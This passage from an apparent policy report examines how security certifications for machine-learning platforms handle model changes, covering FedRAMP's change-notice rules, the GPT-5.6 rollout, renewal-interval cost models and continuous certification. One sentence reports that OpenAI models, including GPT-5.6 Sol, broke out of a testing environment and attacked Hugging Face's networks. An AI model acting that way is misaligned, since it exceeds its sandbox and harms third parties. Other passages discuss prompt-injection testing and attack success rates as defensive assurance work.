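The table includes EUCC, which this report has not mentioned before. It is the EU's version of Common Criteria, an international method for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and security chips. On a machine-learning platform, it would apply to a component, not to the service as a whole.

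| Scheme | Validity | Checks before renewal | After a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 | Three years | A shorter audit about once a year | The company must tell the certification body about major changes to its management system or scope |
| SOC 2 and C5, Type 2 | No expiry date, since the report covers a past period | None by the auditor until the next report | The next report should describe significant changes |
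| FedRAMP, Classes B to D | Continues while the provider follows the rules | An independent assessment at least once a year | Notice that depends on the type of change, or a new assessment if the class changes |
| EUCC | Normally up to five years | The certificate holder watches for vulnerabilities | The certification body reviews the change, and a major one needs a new evaluation |
| HITRUST | One year for e1 and i1, two years for r2 | For r2, an interim assessment after a year | A significant change can put the certification in doubt |
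| AIUC-1 | One year | Technical tests every quarter | The next quarterly test should use the changed agent |

The FedRAMP row follows the programme's 2026 rules. The other rows give each scheme's usual terms. Scheme owners can revise these, so a buyer should confirm the dates and conditions that apply to a given certificate.

A provider with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate could replace every model on its platform without a major change to its management system, and so might have nothing to report. If a SOC 2 report covers the year to March and a new model arrives in April, the first report that could mention the model comes out more than a year later. Some companies fill the gap with a "bridge letter" saying that their controls have not changed, but they write it themselves and no auditor checks it.

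Public lists of certificates may not include dates. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) shows which of its products are in scope for SOC 2, two ISO/IEC standards and FedRAMP, but gives no audit periods or expiry dates for a buyer to compare with a model's release date.

### FedRAMP's yearly assessments

Under FedRAMP's 2026 rules, providers in Classes B, C and D must have an independent assessment at least once a year. Class A providers must instead keep meeting the terms of the framework on which their certification is based, such as SOC 2.

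On the 20x route, the assessor must examine all the Key Security Indicators every year. On the older Rev5 route, the assessor must examine a shorter list of controls every year and all applicable controls at least once every three years. The next assessment must include any control that failed. FedRAMP recommends, but does not require, examining every control each year.

The yearly list for Class C has 80 entries, while the full list has 322 controls. The yearly list includes least privilege, software integrity checks and red-team exercises, all of which an assessor could apply to models. The yearly list for Class B includes penetration testing but none of these three.

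None of the yearly lists includes CM-04, the control that requires a provider to analyse the effects of a change before making it. The omission may not matter much, because the assessor also has to examine compliance with FedRAMP's other rules each year, including those on change notices. Still, a buyer of a Rev5 service should ask when the assessor last examined CM-04.

### Three kinds of significant change

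FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) requires providers in Classes B to D to sort each significant change into one of three types. Moving to another certification class falls outside these types and always requires a new assessment.

| Type of change | Example on a machine-learning platform | Notice to agencies and other necessary parties |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Adding servers to run an existing model | None |
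| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing federal data to new services | Within 10 business days after the provider finishes |
| Transformative | Adding an AI capability that affects federal data in a new way, such as training on it | First plans at least 30 business days before the start and final plans at least 10 before, then two more notices afterwards |

For a transformative change, the provider must send two later notices, one within five business days of finishing the work and the other within five business days of completing the checks on the result. The second must include a copy of the assessment report if there is one. FedRAMP recommends that an independent assessor review the plan first, but only if some of the security decisions need human judgement.

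In both of FedRAMP's AI examples, the category of change depends on what happens to the data. A new model that follows instructions in hostile emails twice as often as the old one would still fit the adaptive example if the prompts stayed in the same approved service. However, FedRAMP's general tests for a transformative change include whether it alters the service's risk profile, so a cautious provider could classify a switch to a much more capable model as transformative.

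The provider makes this decision. In *RFC-0009 Significant Change Notification Technical Assistance*, a draft from May 2025, FedRAMP made the provider "solely responsible" for it and did not expect the provider to consult an assessor about an adaptive change. The draft's examples did not mention AI models, but the 2026 rules added them, so providers now have some guidance.

Some changes are still hard to classify. FedRAMP treats normal fixes and improvements in a regular development cycle as routine. A provider that updates its model every month could classify the updates as routine and send no notice, even though adding a new model under a new name would require one. Giving an existing assistant a payment tool could be adaptive or transformative, depending on where the tool sends the data and what the tool can do with it.

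An agency can check the provider's reasoning for any change that required a notice. The provider must explain the classification in the notice, summarise the effect on customers and say how it will check the affected controls. It must also include its impact analysis and name the person who approved the change. Providers have to keep 12 months of these notices with their certification data. There may be no notice for changes that a provider classed as routine, and the provider only has to show its records to FedRAMP on request.

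In an emergency, a provider can make even a transformative change without advance notice, but it must send the notices and complete any appropriate assessment afterwards. FedRAMP may require a provider under a corrective action plan to delay changes or get approval for them.

Providers on both routes could adopt the change rules from 4 July 2026, and new 20x certifications have had to follow them since that date. New Rev5 certifications and all existing certifications must follow them from 1 January 2027. The grace period for existing Rev5 services ends on 1 June 2027. For 20x services, it ends with the first independent assessment that starts after 1 January 2027, which could be late in the year. The rules on yearly assessments have the same starting dates, but their grace period on both routes ends with the first assessment completed after 1 January 2027.

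### Why FedRAMP stopped requiring approval

Before these rules, a provider had to ask an agency for permission to make a significant change. If it did not ask, the agency could suspend or revoke its authorization, according to the National Law Review.

FedRAMP's *RFC-0007 Significant Change Notification Standard*, a draft from April 2025, proposed replacing advance approval with notices. It called the old process a "devastating bottleneck". One agency could hold up an improvement that many others wanted. The delays also encouraged providers to run separate government versions of their services, and FedRAMP argued that obstructing improvements made the services less secure. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications* explains that a White House memo had already asked for a process without advance approval.

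FedRAMP opened the new process to providers generally in February 2026. Its *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) says the programme hopes most Rev5 providers will adopt the process by the end of the year.

The draft would have kept a much stronger check on transformative changes. An independent assessor would have had to agree to each change beforehand and begin assessing the result within a day of the change. The final rules are faster because they require neither step. But an agency can no longer rely on an assessor to refuse a planned change, so if it objects, it has to raise the matter with the provider or reconsider its own authorization.

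The argument for releasing changes quickly is strongest for security fixes, because an attacker can use a known flaw while the provider waits for approval. It is weaker for a new model, which may fix some weaknesses and introduce others.

### GPT-5.6 in OpenAI's certified service

OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to the general public on 9 July 2026, after staggering the rollout at the US government's request, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). The news that federal agencies could use the models came in August, but an OpenAI spokesperson told Kelley that federal customers got access one day after the public release. Staff at the Department of Health and Human Services could use several of the models from late July.

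The models became available under OpenAI's existing certification, dated 9 January 2026 in FedRAMP's listing. OpenAI first showed GPT-5.6 to selected partners in late June, so the assessment for that certification almost certainly did not include it.

Under the 2026 rules, the deadline for notice depends on how the change is classified. If the new models were an adaptive change that OpenAI finished on 10 July, the notice was due by 24 July, two weeks after agencies could start using them. If they were a transformative change, the first notice was due in late May, about a month before OpenAI showed the models to its partners. The adaptive category is the more natural fit, because OpenAI added its own models to its own approved service.

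These deadlines did not yet bind OpenAI, unless it had chosen to adopt the rules early. Its certification came from the 20x pilot, which had its own version of the process. The pilot edition of FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications* required participants in the second phase to show "significant progress" towards following that version before they applied. In April 2026 OpenAI said it would add features to the government service through the notification process, so agencies had reason to expect a notice.

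It is not publicly known whether they received one. Kelley does not mention a notice or a reassessment, and OpenAI's public pages about the service do not make this clear either.

The lack of a public notice is weak evidence that OpenAI sent none. FedRAMP requires providers to notify the necessary parties and keep the notices with their certification data, but it doesn't require them to publish the notices. An agency that uses the service can ask OpenAI for the notice, the impact analysis and the results of any checks. A private company that treats the certification as a sign of security may not be able to get these documents.

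The government tested GPT-5.6 for weeks before its broad release, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*. Officials may have learned a good deal about the model, but FedRAMP does not require a change notice to include the results of such tests, so an agency should not assume the certification package contains them.

GPT-5.6 was also only one of the changes. In October 2026 OpenAI's help page for the government service said that dated versions of models, called snapshots, were available "as they are released" and that legacy models were not. An agency that had tested its assistant with an older model could therefore have lost access to that model. By November, OpenAI was offering government customers every flagship GPT model in its commercial API. This may let an agency use a model it has tested for longer, but only while OpenAI still sells it.

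### New behaviour on the same infrastructure

The main objection to treating a new model as an adaptive change is that the model's behaviour can change a lot while the infrastructure stays the same. Moving from Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Opus 5, for example, more than halved the attack success rate in Gray Swan's test. A change for the worse could be just as large, and agencies could be using the more vulnerable model before they received the notice.

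If an attacker takes control of an assistant, a new model with stronger hacking skills may also cause more harm than the old one, even with the same permissions. Kelley reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was one of several OpenAI models that carried out an automated attack on the networks of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after a breach from a testing environment. This did not happen in the government service and does not show that the service was insecure.

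It would be better to test the new model before it replaces the old one than to go back to requiring an agency's prior approval for the change. Prior approval would not solve the problem, because it would also have delayed the safer Claude model.

Provision 5.4.1-2 of ETSI's EN 304 223 recommends, but does not require, that developers treat a major update as a new version of the model and test its security again. The standard does not define "major".

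The duty to rerun evaluations before using a released model (5.2.3-3) is firmer. System Operators must also tell End-users before updating a model (5.2.3-4). For a new model, this is stricter than FedRAMP's adaptive category, which allows notice after the change. Developers who revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning must repeat the checks and sanitisation of its data and inputs (5.2.1-4.1).

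Suppose the insurer's provider plans to replace the model behind the claims assistant. As the System Operator, the insurer has to repeat its evaluation and warn its staff before the change. To do this properly, it needs to try the new model while the old one is still running. ETSI recommends, but does not require, that developers offer preview access and numbered versions of their interfaces (5.4.1-3). The insurer should therefore put both in its contract, with a minimum notice period long enough to rerun its tests.

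Testing before the switch may miss problems. ETSI also recommends monitoring a system's performance for sudden or gradual changes that could affect security (5.4.2-4). The insurer could regularly run a fixed set of honest and hostile claims through the claims assistant, even when the provider has not announced a change. A sudden difference in the results would be a reason to ask the provider what it had altered.

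### How encryption certificates discouraged patching

If a certificate covers only the exact version an assessor tested, a provider may put off a security fix to keep the certificate. This has been a problem with encryption in US government systems.

US federal agencies must use cryptographic modules that have passed validation under FIPS 140, a government standard. A module is the software or hardware that carries out encryption and related functions. Suppose a provider uses version 1.0 of a validated module and someone finds a flaw in it. The supplier fixes the flaw in version 1.1, but that version has not been validated. The provider can keep using version 1.0 despite the flaw or install version 1.1 without validation.

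The wait for the new validation can be long. In July 2026, 285 modules were under active review and another 234 were in laboratory testing, according to FedRAMP.

FedRAMP (2025) generally preferred the patch. Its January 2025 policy required providers to update promptly, if feasible, when a newer version would remove the known flaw, even if that version had not been validated. Providers that relied on patched versions also had to keep evidence that the updated major versions were submitted for validation within six months of release. The policy allowed exceptions. For example, keeping the validated module could be less risky if other safeguards already blocked the attack.

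The policy led at least one supplier, the encryption software maker Bouncy Castle (2025), to begin providing patches for its certified modules. It told customers that they could now install them "without breaking compliance", as long as the cryptographic functions stayed the same. This suggests that some customers had avoided patches to stay compliant, though it does not show how many did so or whether any attacker benefited.

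A validation can also lose its status when the software has not changed. All validations under the older edition, FIPS 140-2, were due to become "historical" on 21 September 2026, whether or not anyone had found a flaw in the modules. FedRAMP told providers whose replacement modules were still awaiting validation to move to the new module before it was validated or stay on the old one, and to record either choice as a risk.

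Certificates for AI could create the same incentive. If the insurer's certificate named one model version and lapsed with any change, the provider might keep that version even after a more resistant one came out. It might also delay improving a filter that was letting attacks through. A test report should still give the exact version number, but the whole certificate should not lapse when that version is replaced.

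FedRAMP's current encryption rules treat fixes and new functions differently. *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) accepts patched versions of validated modules, but a note added in October 2026 excludes any new algorithms that arrive with a patch, because nobody has validated them. FedRAMP's change rules don't make this distinction for AI. A completely new model can enter an approved service as an adaptive change.

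The comparison is limited because NIST can test an encryption algorithm automatically with each release, while no comparable test would settle whether a model is secure. But a buyer can still use the same distinction in a contract. The insurer could let its provider fix filters and vulnerable software immediately and give notice afterwards, but require advance notice and a new prompt-injection test before a different model starts handling claims.

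## Deciding how often to renew

An assessment can go out of date because the provider has changed the service or because attackers have found a new way into an unchanged one. A renewal interval has to allow for both, and a check that catches one may miss the other.

### How fast services and attacks change

Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026. It was the developer's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). The pace had been very uneven. The model Google released on 30 September was its first proprietary one above the cheaper Flash class in over seven months, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Google had meanwhile released four Flash models in 106 days, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026).

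Few customers encounter every release, because some releases go only to selected users and others are in a different price class. But Constantin (2026) reported in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* that Neon had replaced Argon in the Gemini app. The app's users therefore had a different model within seven weeks of Argon's first appearance. Retraining, fresh data, new surrounding software and new tools can each invalidate earlier evidence too, according to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026).

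How quickly attackers learn is harder to measure, because they do not announce new methods. The growth of MITRE's ATLAS catalogue is a rough sign, but some of it may reflect better cataloguing. Individual cases show that what attackers learn can have a large effect. Researchers found the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot when companies were already using it, and CAISI's new attacks worked far more often than known ones.

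### How long the assessed version keeps running

Suppose material changes arrive at random, at an average rate of r a year. The chance that none has arrived by time t after an assessment is e^(−rt). Averaging this over a renewal interval of T years gives the share of the interval during which the assessed version is still running:

share = (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)

The table shows this share for three rates. The highest, 22 a year, is the pace of Google's releases in the seven weeks after Argon.

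| Material changes a year | Renewal every month | Every three months | Every year | Every three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 88% | 63% | 32% |
| 6 | 79% | 52% | 17% | 6% |
| 22 | 46% | 18% | 5% | 2% |

If a service changes six times a year, a three-year certificate describes the running version for about 6% of the certificate's life, a one-year certificate for 17% and a three-month certificate for 52%. The assessed version lasts two months on average whatever the renewal interval, so a longer interval mostly adds time when the evidence is about a version that is no longer running.

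The formula makes one optimistic assumption, that the assessor reports on the day of the test. If the report takes two months to write, there is only a 37% chance that the tested version is still running when the buyer reads the report.

Real changes also do not arrive at a steady random rate. If a provider makes the same number of changes in a few bursts, the assessed version stays in service longer than the formula predicts, provided the assessor doesn't test in the middle of a burst. If the provider changes the model exactly every two months and the assessor tests just after a change, a quarterly assessment describes the running service 67% of the time, rather than the 52% the formula predicts. Scheduling the test just after a planned release therefore keeps the assessment current for longer.

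The share does not measure how secure the service is. It can be low even when the new version is safer than the old one. A customer who keeps one version for three years would score 100%, even if attackers had learned to break it in the first month.

### Balancing the cost of assessments against losses

A buyer choosing an interval also has to consider what an unnoticed problem would cost. Let C be the cost of one assessment, m the number of harmful changes a year, and h the yearly loss from each undetected harmful change. A harmful change can be a worse model, a permission set too wide, or a newly invented attack.

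Assessments cost C/T a year. If each one finds every harmful change, a change goes unnoticed for half an interval on average, and the total is

yearly cost = C/T + mhT/2.

The first term falls as the interval gets longer and the second rises. The sum is lowest where the two are equal, at

T = √(2C/(mh)).

Suppose an assessment of the insurer's claims assistant costs $100,000, two harmful changes occur each year, and each would cost $400,000 a year if it continued. With these invented figures, the best interval between assessments is six months.

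| Interval | Assessments per year | Losses per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | $400,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| Six months | $200,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| One year | $100,000 | $400,000 | $500,000 |
| Three years | $33,000 | $1,200,000 | $1,233,000 |

Nobody will know m and h precisely, but the result is not very sensitive to them. Because of the square root, estimating h at a quarter of its true value only doubles the interval. In the example, renewing every three months or every year instead of every six months raises the total by a quarter.

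If automated checks catch three quarters of the harmful changes immediately, m falls from 2 to 0.5 and the best interval becomes one year. The total falls to $200,000 plus the price of the checks, so the checks save the insurer money if they cost less than $200,000 a year.

The model treats losses as building up steadily, but a leaked medical file can do all its damage at once. For such a loss, renewing more often helps less than preventing the assistant from accessing the file. The model also leaves out any delay between an assessor finding a problem and someone repairing it.

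The party that pays for the assessment may not be the one that suffers the loss. If the provider would bear only a tenth of the $400,000 loss, its own best interval is about 19 months, although six months is best for everyone together. Buyers therefore have a good reason to put the interval in the contract instead of leaving it to the provider.

### Calendar dates, changes and continuous checks

| When someone checks | Changes to the service | New attacks | Main weakness |
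|---|---|---|---|
| On fixed dates | Found at the next date | Found at the next date, if the assessor looks for them | Long gaps |
| After each material change | Found quickly, if the provider reports the change | Missed while the service stays the same | The provider decides what counts as material |
| Continuously, by software | Found within hours, if the software measures them | Missed until someone adds them to the checks | Software can measure only some requirements |

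With fixed renewal dates, nobody has to decide whether something has happened that calls for renewal. But companies also know when they will be audited and can save their best efforts for then. *Continuous Auditing and Continuous Certification of Cloud Services in MEDINA* (Suhonen and Martínez, 2024) reports that some companies treat certification as an annual project and do most of the work just before the audit. A provider could also save money between audits by cutting the staff who respond to incidents.

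Renewal after every change is expensive if it means a complete assessment. With six changes a year at $100,000 per assessment, the insurer would pay $600,000 a year, which is more than the total cost of yearly renewal in the table, including losses. A *White paper* (2026) on defence software argues that certifying a system from scratch after each patch cannot keep up with weekly updates.

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a rule that is cheaper to follow. Each piece of evidence has an expiry date and a list of the components it depends on. When a component changes, the response depends on how large the change is and how much the evidence relied on that component.

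| Size of the change | Evidence that depends critically on the component | Evidence that depends on it to some extent | Evidence that barely depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Review | Stands | Stands |
| Minor | Retest | Review | Stands |
| Major | Invalid | Retest | Review |

If the insurer's provider replaces the model, the prompt-injection test result becomes invalid because it depended critically on that model. The payment-limit test may need only a review, since the limit is in ordinary software. The data-centre audit remains valid. Under "retest", the insurer has a deadline. Until then, it can keep running the assistant on the old evidence but cannot give it more authority.

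The rule depends on someone listing the dependencies honestly. If the evidence lists none, Srivastava requires a retest after any change larger than a patch. A provider could still divide a major change into twenty patches, and he lets each organisation limit how many may accumulate. He describes the table as illustrative defaults that nobody has validated. It is still a better starting point for a contract than a clause under which any change cancels everything, because it gives the provider no reason to delay a small fix.

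Fixed-date and change-based checks work best together. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) calls for reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes, and when someone identifies an unanticipated risk. Only the last triggers a prompt reassessment when attackers learn something new.

### Research on continuous certification

Researchers have worked for years on replacing occasional audits of cloud services with continuous ones. *Trust is Good, Control is Better* (Lins, Schneider and Sunyaev, 2018) argues that multi-year validity periods cast doubt on a certificate's reliability, and that auditors should check selected criteria continuously. It also found that outside auditors could not use most of the existing methods for doing so.

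*Designing Monitoring Systems for Continuous Certification of Cloud Services* (Lins, Schneider and colleagues, 2019) compares two ways of collecting evidence for certification. In test-based certification, the certifier sends inputs to the service and examines the outputs. In monitoring-based certification, the provider collects data about its own systems and passes it to the certifier. Providers often refuse to give certifiers the access that testing requires. They are more willing to monitor their own systems, but they can then manipulate the data.

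Testing a model is easier than this comparison suggests. An assessor can send hostile text through the endpoint that customers use and see how the model responds, without access to the provider's servers. The assessor should use an ordinary account so that the provider cannot recognise the tests and treat them differently.

MEDINA, an EU research project that ended in 2023, built a working prototype for the planned EU cloud certification scheme, EUCS. Its researchers defined more than 150 metrics, one of which checks every hour whether a virtual machine's malware protection is on. The software compares each result with a target and determines whether a deviation is minor or serious enough to warrant revoking the certificate. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the EU's summary of the results, the prototype monitors a subset of the controls at the scheme's highest level.

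Suhonen and Martínez, who worked on MEDINA, do not expect full automation. Software can check whether a company has a written policy, but an auditor may have to interview staff to learn whether they follow it. The first audit also takes more work than before, because the auditor has to check that the monitoring covers the whole scope, reports accurately and resists tampering. Suhonen and Martínez expect later audits to take less work. MEDINA's successor, *EMERALD* (2025), says the earlier project left several problems unsolved, including how to collect evidence consistently across all the layers of a cloud service.

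Adoption of continuous certification has lagged behind the research. None of the practitioners whom Lins and colleagues interviewed had adopted it. *Drivers vs. Inhibitors*, a 2018 survey of 115 cloud providers by Teigeler, Lins and Sunyaev, found that expected advantages made providers more willing to adopt it, while obstacles such as complexity had no significant effect. But the survey measured providers' intentions before they could try continuous certification, and obstacles tend to look smaller before the work starts. A lack of shared standards is another problem. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Continuous Auditing and Continuous Certification* says that the industry already does much of this auditing, but that customers cannot take full advantage of it without such standards.

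The most recent work turns written requirements into checks that a computer can run. In *Developing Security Metrics for Automated Compliance Checking*, Kunz, Haas and colleagues (2026) take a C5 criterion on encrypting customers' data in transit and derive a check on which protocol each resource uses. Their open collection of metrics already has a category for AI, and its maintainers are working on metrics for Germany's AIC4.

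Kunz and colleagues warn that a metric can stop measuring security once companies start working towards it. The danger is greater for models than for encryption, because a server either uses the required protocol or does not, while a model can pass a daily check with familiar emails and still fail on new ones. The daily check should therefore not replace a test with new attacks.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

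The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has dealt with a similar problem. Developers want to improve AI devices after approval, but a significant change used to require a new application. Under guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024, a developer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with the original application. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* lists the plan's three parts: a description of the permitted changes, a protocol with acceptance criteria fixed in advance, and an assessment of benefits and risks. If an update stays within the plan and meets the criteria, the developer can release it without applying again.

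*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes one such update to Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a lung disease from CT scans. Version 1 used only the scans, and version 2 adds the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The developers ran both versions on the same 300 patients. Under the plan, the results had to rule out a fall of more than 10 percentage points in either measure of accuracy.

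| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: patients with the disease whom the software identified | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity: other patients whom it correctly cleared | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed because the plan required only that it not be much worse. Both intervals include zero, so the results do not show that it is better. The standard is sensible for an update, but a 10-point margin is wide for software that finds fewer than half of the patients with the disease.

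Such plans were still uncommon in 2024. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them in 28 of the 168 AI devices authorized that year, or 16.7%. The final guidance came out only in December, so later figures may be higher.

The insurer could write a similar plan into its contract. The plan would let the provider replace the model with a newer one from the same family, but not add a tool or widen a permission. Before the switch, both models receive the same hostile emails and honest claims. The new model may go live if its attack success rate is no more than one percentage point higher and it handles honest claims about as well. Each new model should be compared with the version that the assessor originally tested, because if each update could be one point worse than the last, ten updates could add ten points.

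The insurer has to change a medical plan before using it, because attackers adapt to the software they target. Part of the insurer's test therefore has to consist of new attacks written for the new model. In the medical case, the same 300 patients remain a fair test for version 3 as long as the developers do not tune the software to them, because lung disease does not adapt to the software that detects it.

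### Cost, assessor capacity and superficial audits

Frequent renewal could drive out small providers, who have fewer customers to share the cost. Carnegie Endowment (2022) warned that certification can take a lot of time and money and delay new products. The cost formula partly addresses this problem, since it gives longer intervals when an undetected problem would cost less. If that cost were $25,000 a year at a small provider instead of $400,000, the best interval in the example would rise from six months to two years. But the interval should depend on the possible harm, not the company's size. A start-up whose agent approves payments for a large insurer needs frequent tests, and it can reduce their cost by relying on its cloud host's audit and paying only for tests of the agent.

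The shortage of qualified people is a stronger objection. Moving every platform from yearly to quarterly assessments would quadruple the work, and the number of people who can run a good prompt-injection campaign is unlikely to grow as quickly. The Carnegie Endowment noted that governments already struggle to audit cloud services. If demand grows faster than the supply of assessors, buyers may get the kind of rushed report that damaged confidence in SOC 2.

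Rushed assessments can cancel the benefit of frequent ones. Suppose each assessment has only a chance d of finding a given problem. The problem then lasts for an average of

T × (1/d − 1/2).

Two thorough assessments a year (d = 1) leave a problem in place for three months on average, while four superficial ones that each miss half the problems leave it for four and a half. The second figure is optimistic because it assumes that each assessment has an independent chance of finding the problem. An assessor who repeats last quarter's tests will probably miss the same problems again.

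Buyers can therefore ask what the assessor did differently this time. They can also require part of each assessment to cover something chosen at random, so the provider cannot prepare for it. Srivastava recommends reserving some of the monitoring budget for random audits because, if nobody looks at part of a system, the lack of reported problems there does not show that there are none.

### A schedule for each layer

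Using a single interval for the whole platform wastes money on parts that rarely change and leaves too long a gap for parts that change often. The cost formula can give a separate interval for each layer. The table uses invented figures for the insurer's assistant and keeps the loss from each undetected problem at $400,000 a year.

| Layer | Cost of one assessment | Harmful changes a year that automated checks miss | Best interval |
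|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | $100,000 | 0.5 | One year |
| Model | $25,000 | 0.5 | Six months |
| Connected tools | $12,500 | 1 | Three months |

The tools get the shortest interval because testing them is quick and people often change the tools' permissions. An assessor can send forbidden payment commands straight to the tool and finish in a few days. An infrastructure audit takes much longer, and yearly schemes already cover most of what it checks.

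These intervals set the longest time between independent assessments. Other checks fill the gaps:

| Layer | Independent assessment | Before or after a change | Automated checks in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Every year: access, separation of customers, patching, recovery | Reassess the affected part after a move to a new region, host or subcontractor | Hourly checks of encryption, access settings and exposed databases |
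| Model | Every six months: new hostile emails and adaptive campaigns | Compare the old and new models before the switch | A daily set of hostile and honest claims, and an alert if the version changes |
| Connected tools | Every three months: forbidden commands, spending limits, approved destinations | Test any new tool or wider permission before it goes live | An alert whenever someone changes a permission or limit |

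For comparison, Srivastava's illustrative defaults for serious possible harm limit an authorization to 90 days if the controls are unproven and 180 days if independent tests have verified them. An insurer that has never had its payment limits tested should therefore start with the shorter period for the model as well.

None of the dates in the schedule would change because of a new attack on an unchanged system, so the insurer needs one more rule. When someone publishes an attack on a similar assistant, the insurer tries it on its own assistant within a week and adds it to the daily set. *A Continuous Risk Assessment Methodology for Cloud Infrastructures* (2022) distinguishes checking a service against fixed requirements from quickly assessing new threats. A provider that does the first perfectly may still have nobody assigned to assess new threats.

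Each finding on the certificate should have its own expiry date. The finding on prompt injection would lapse after six months or when the model changes, while the finding on the data centre would last the full year. The provider could then install a safer model without losing the whole certificate, and the insurer could see which evidence was still current.

The intervals should change as evidence comes in. If the six-monthly tests keep finding problems that the daily checks missed, m is higher than the insurer assumed, and the insurer should test more often or improve the checks. If several thorough tests in a row find nothing, it can try testing the model less often. The drug company, which decides for itself when to replace its fine-tuned model, could reasonably start with a yearly test for leaked research data and repeat it after each new round of fine-tuning.
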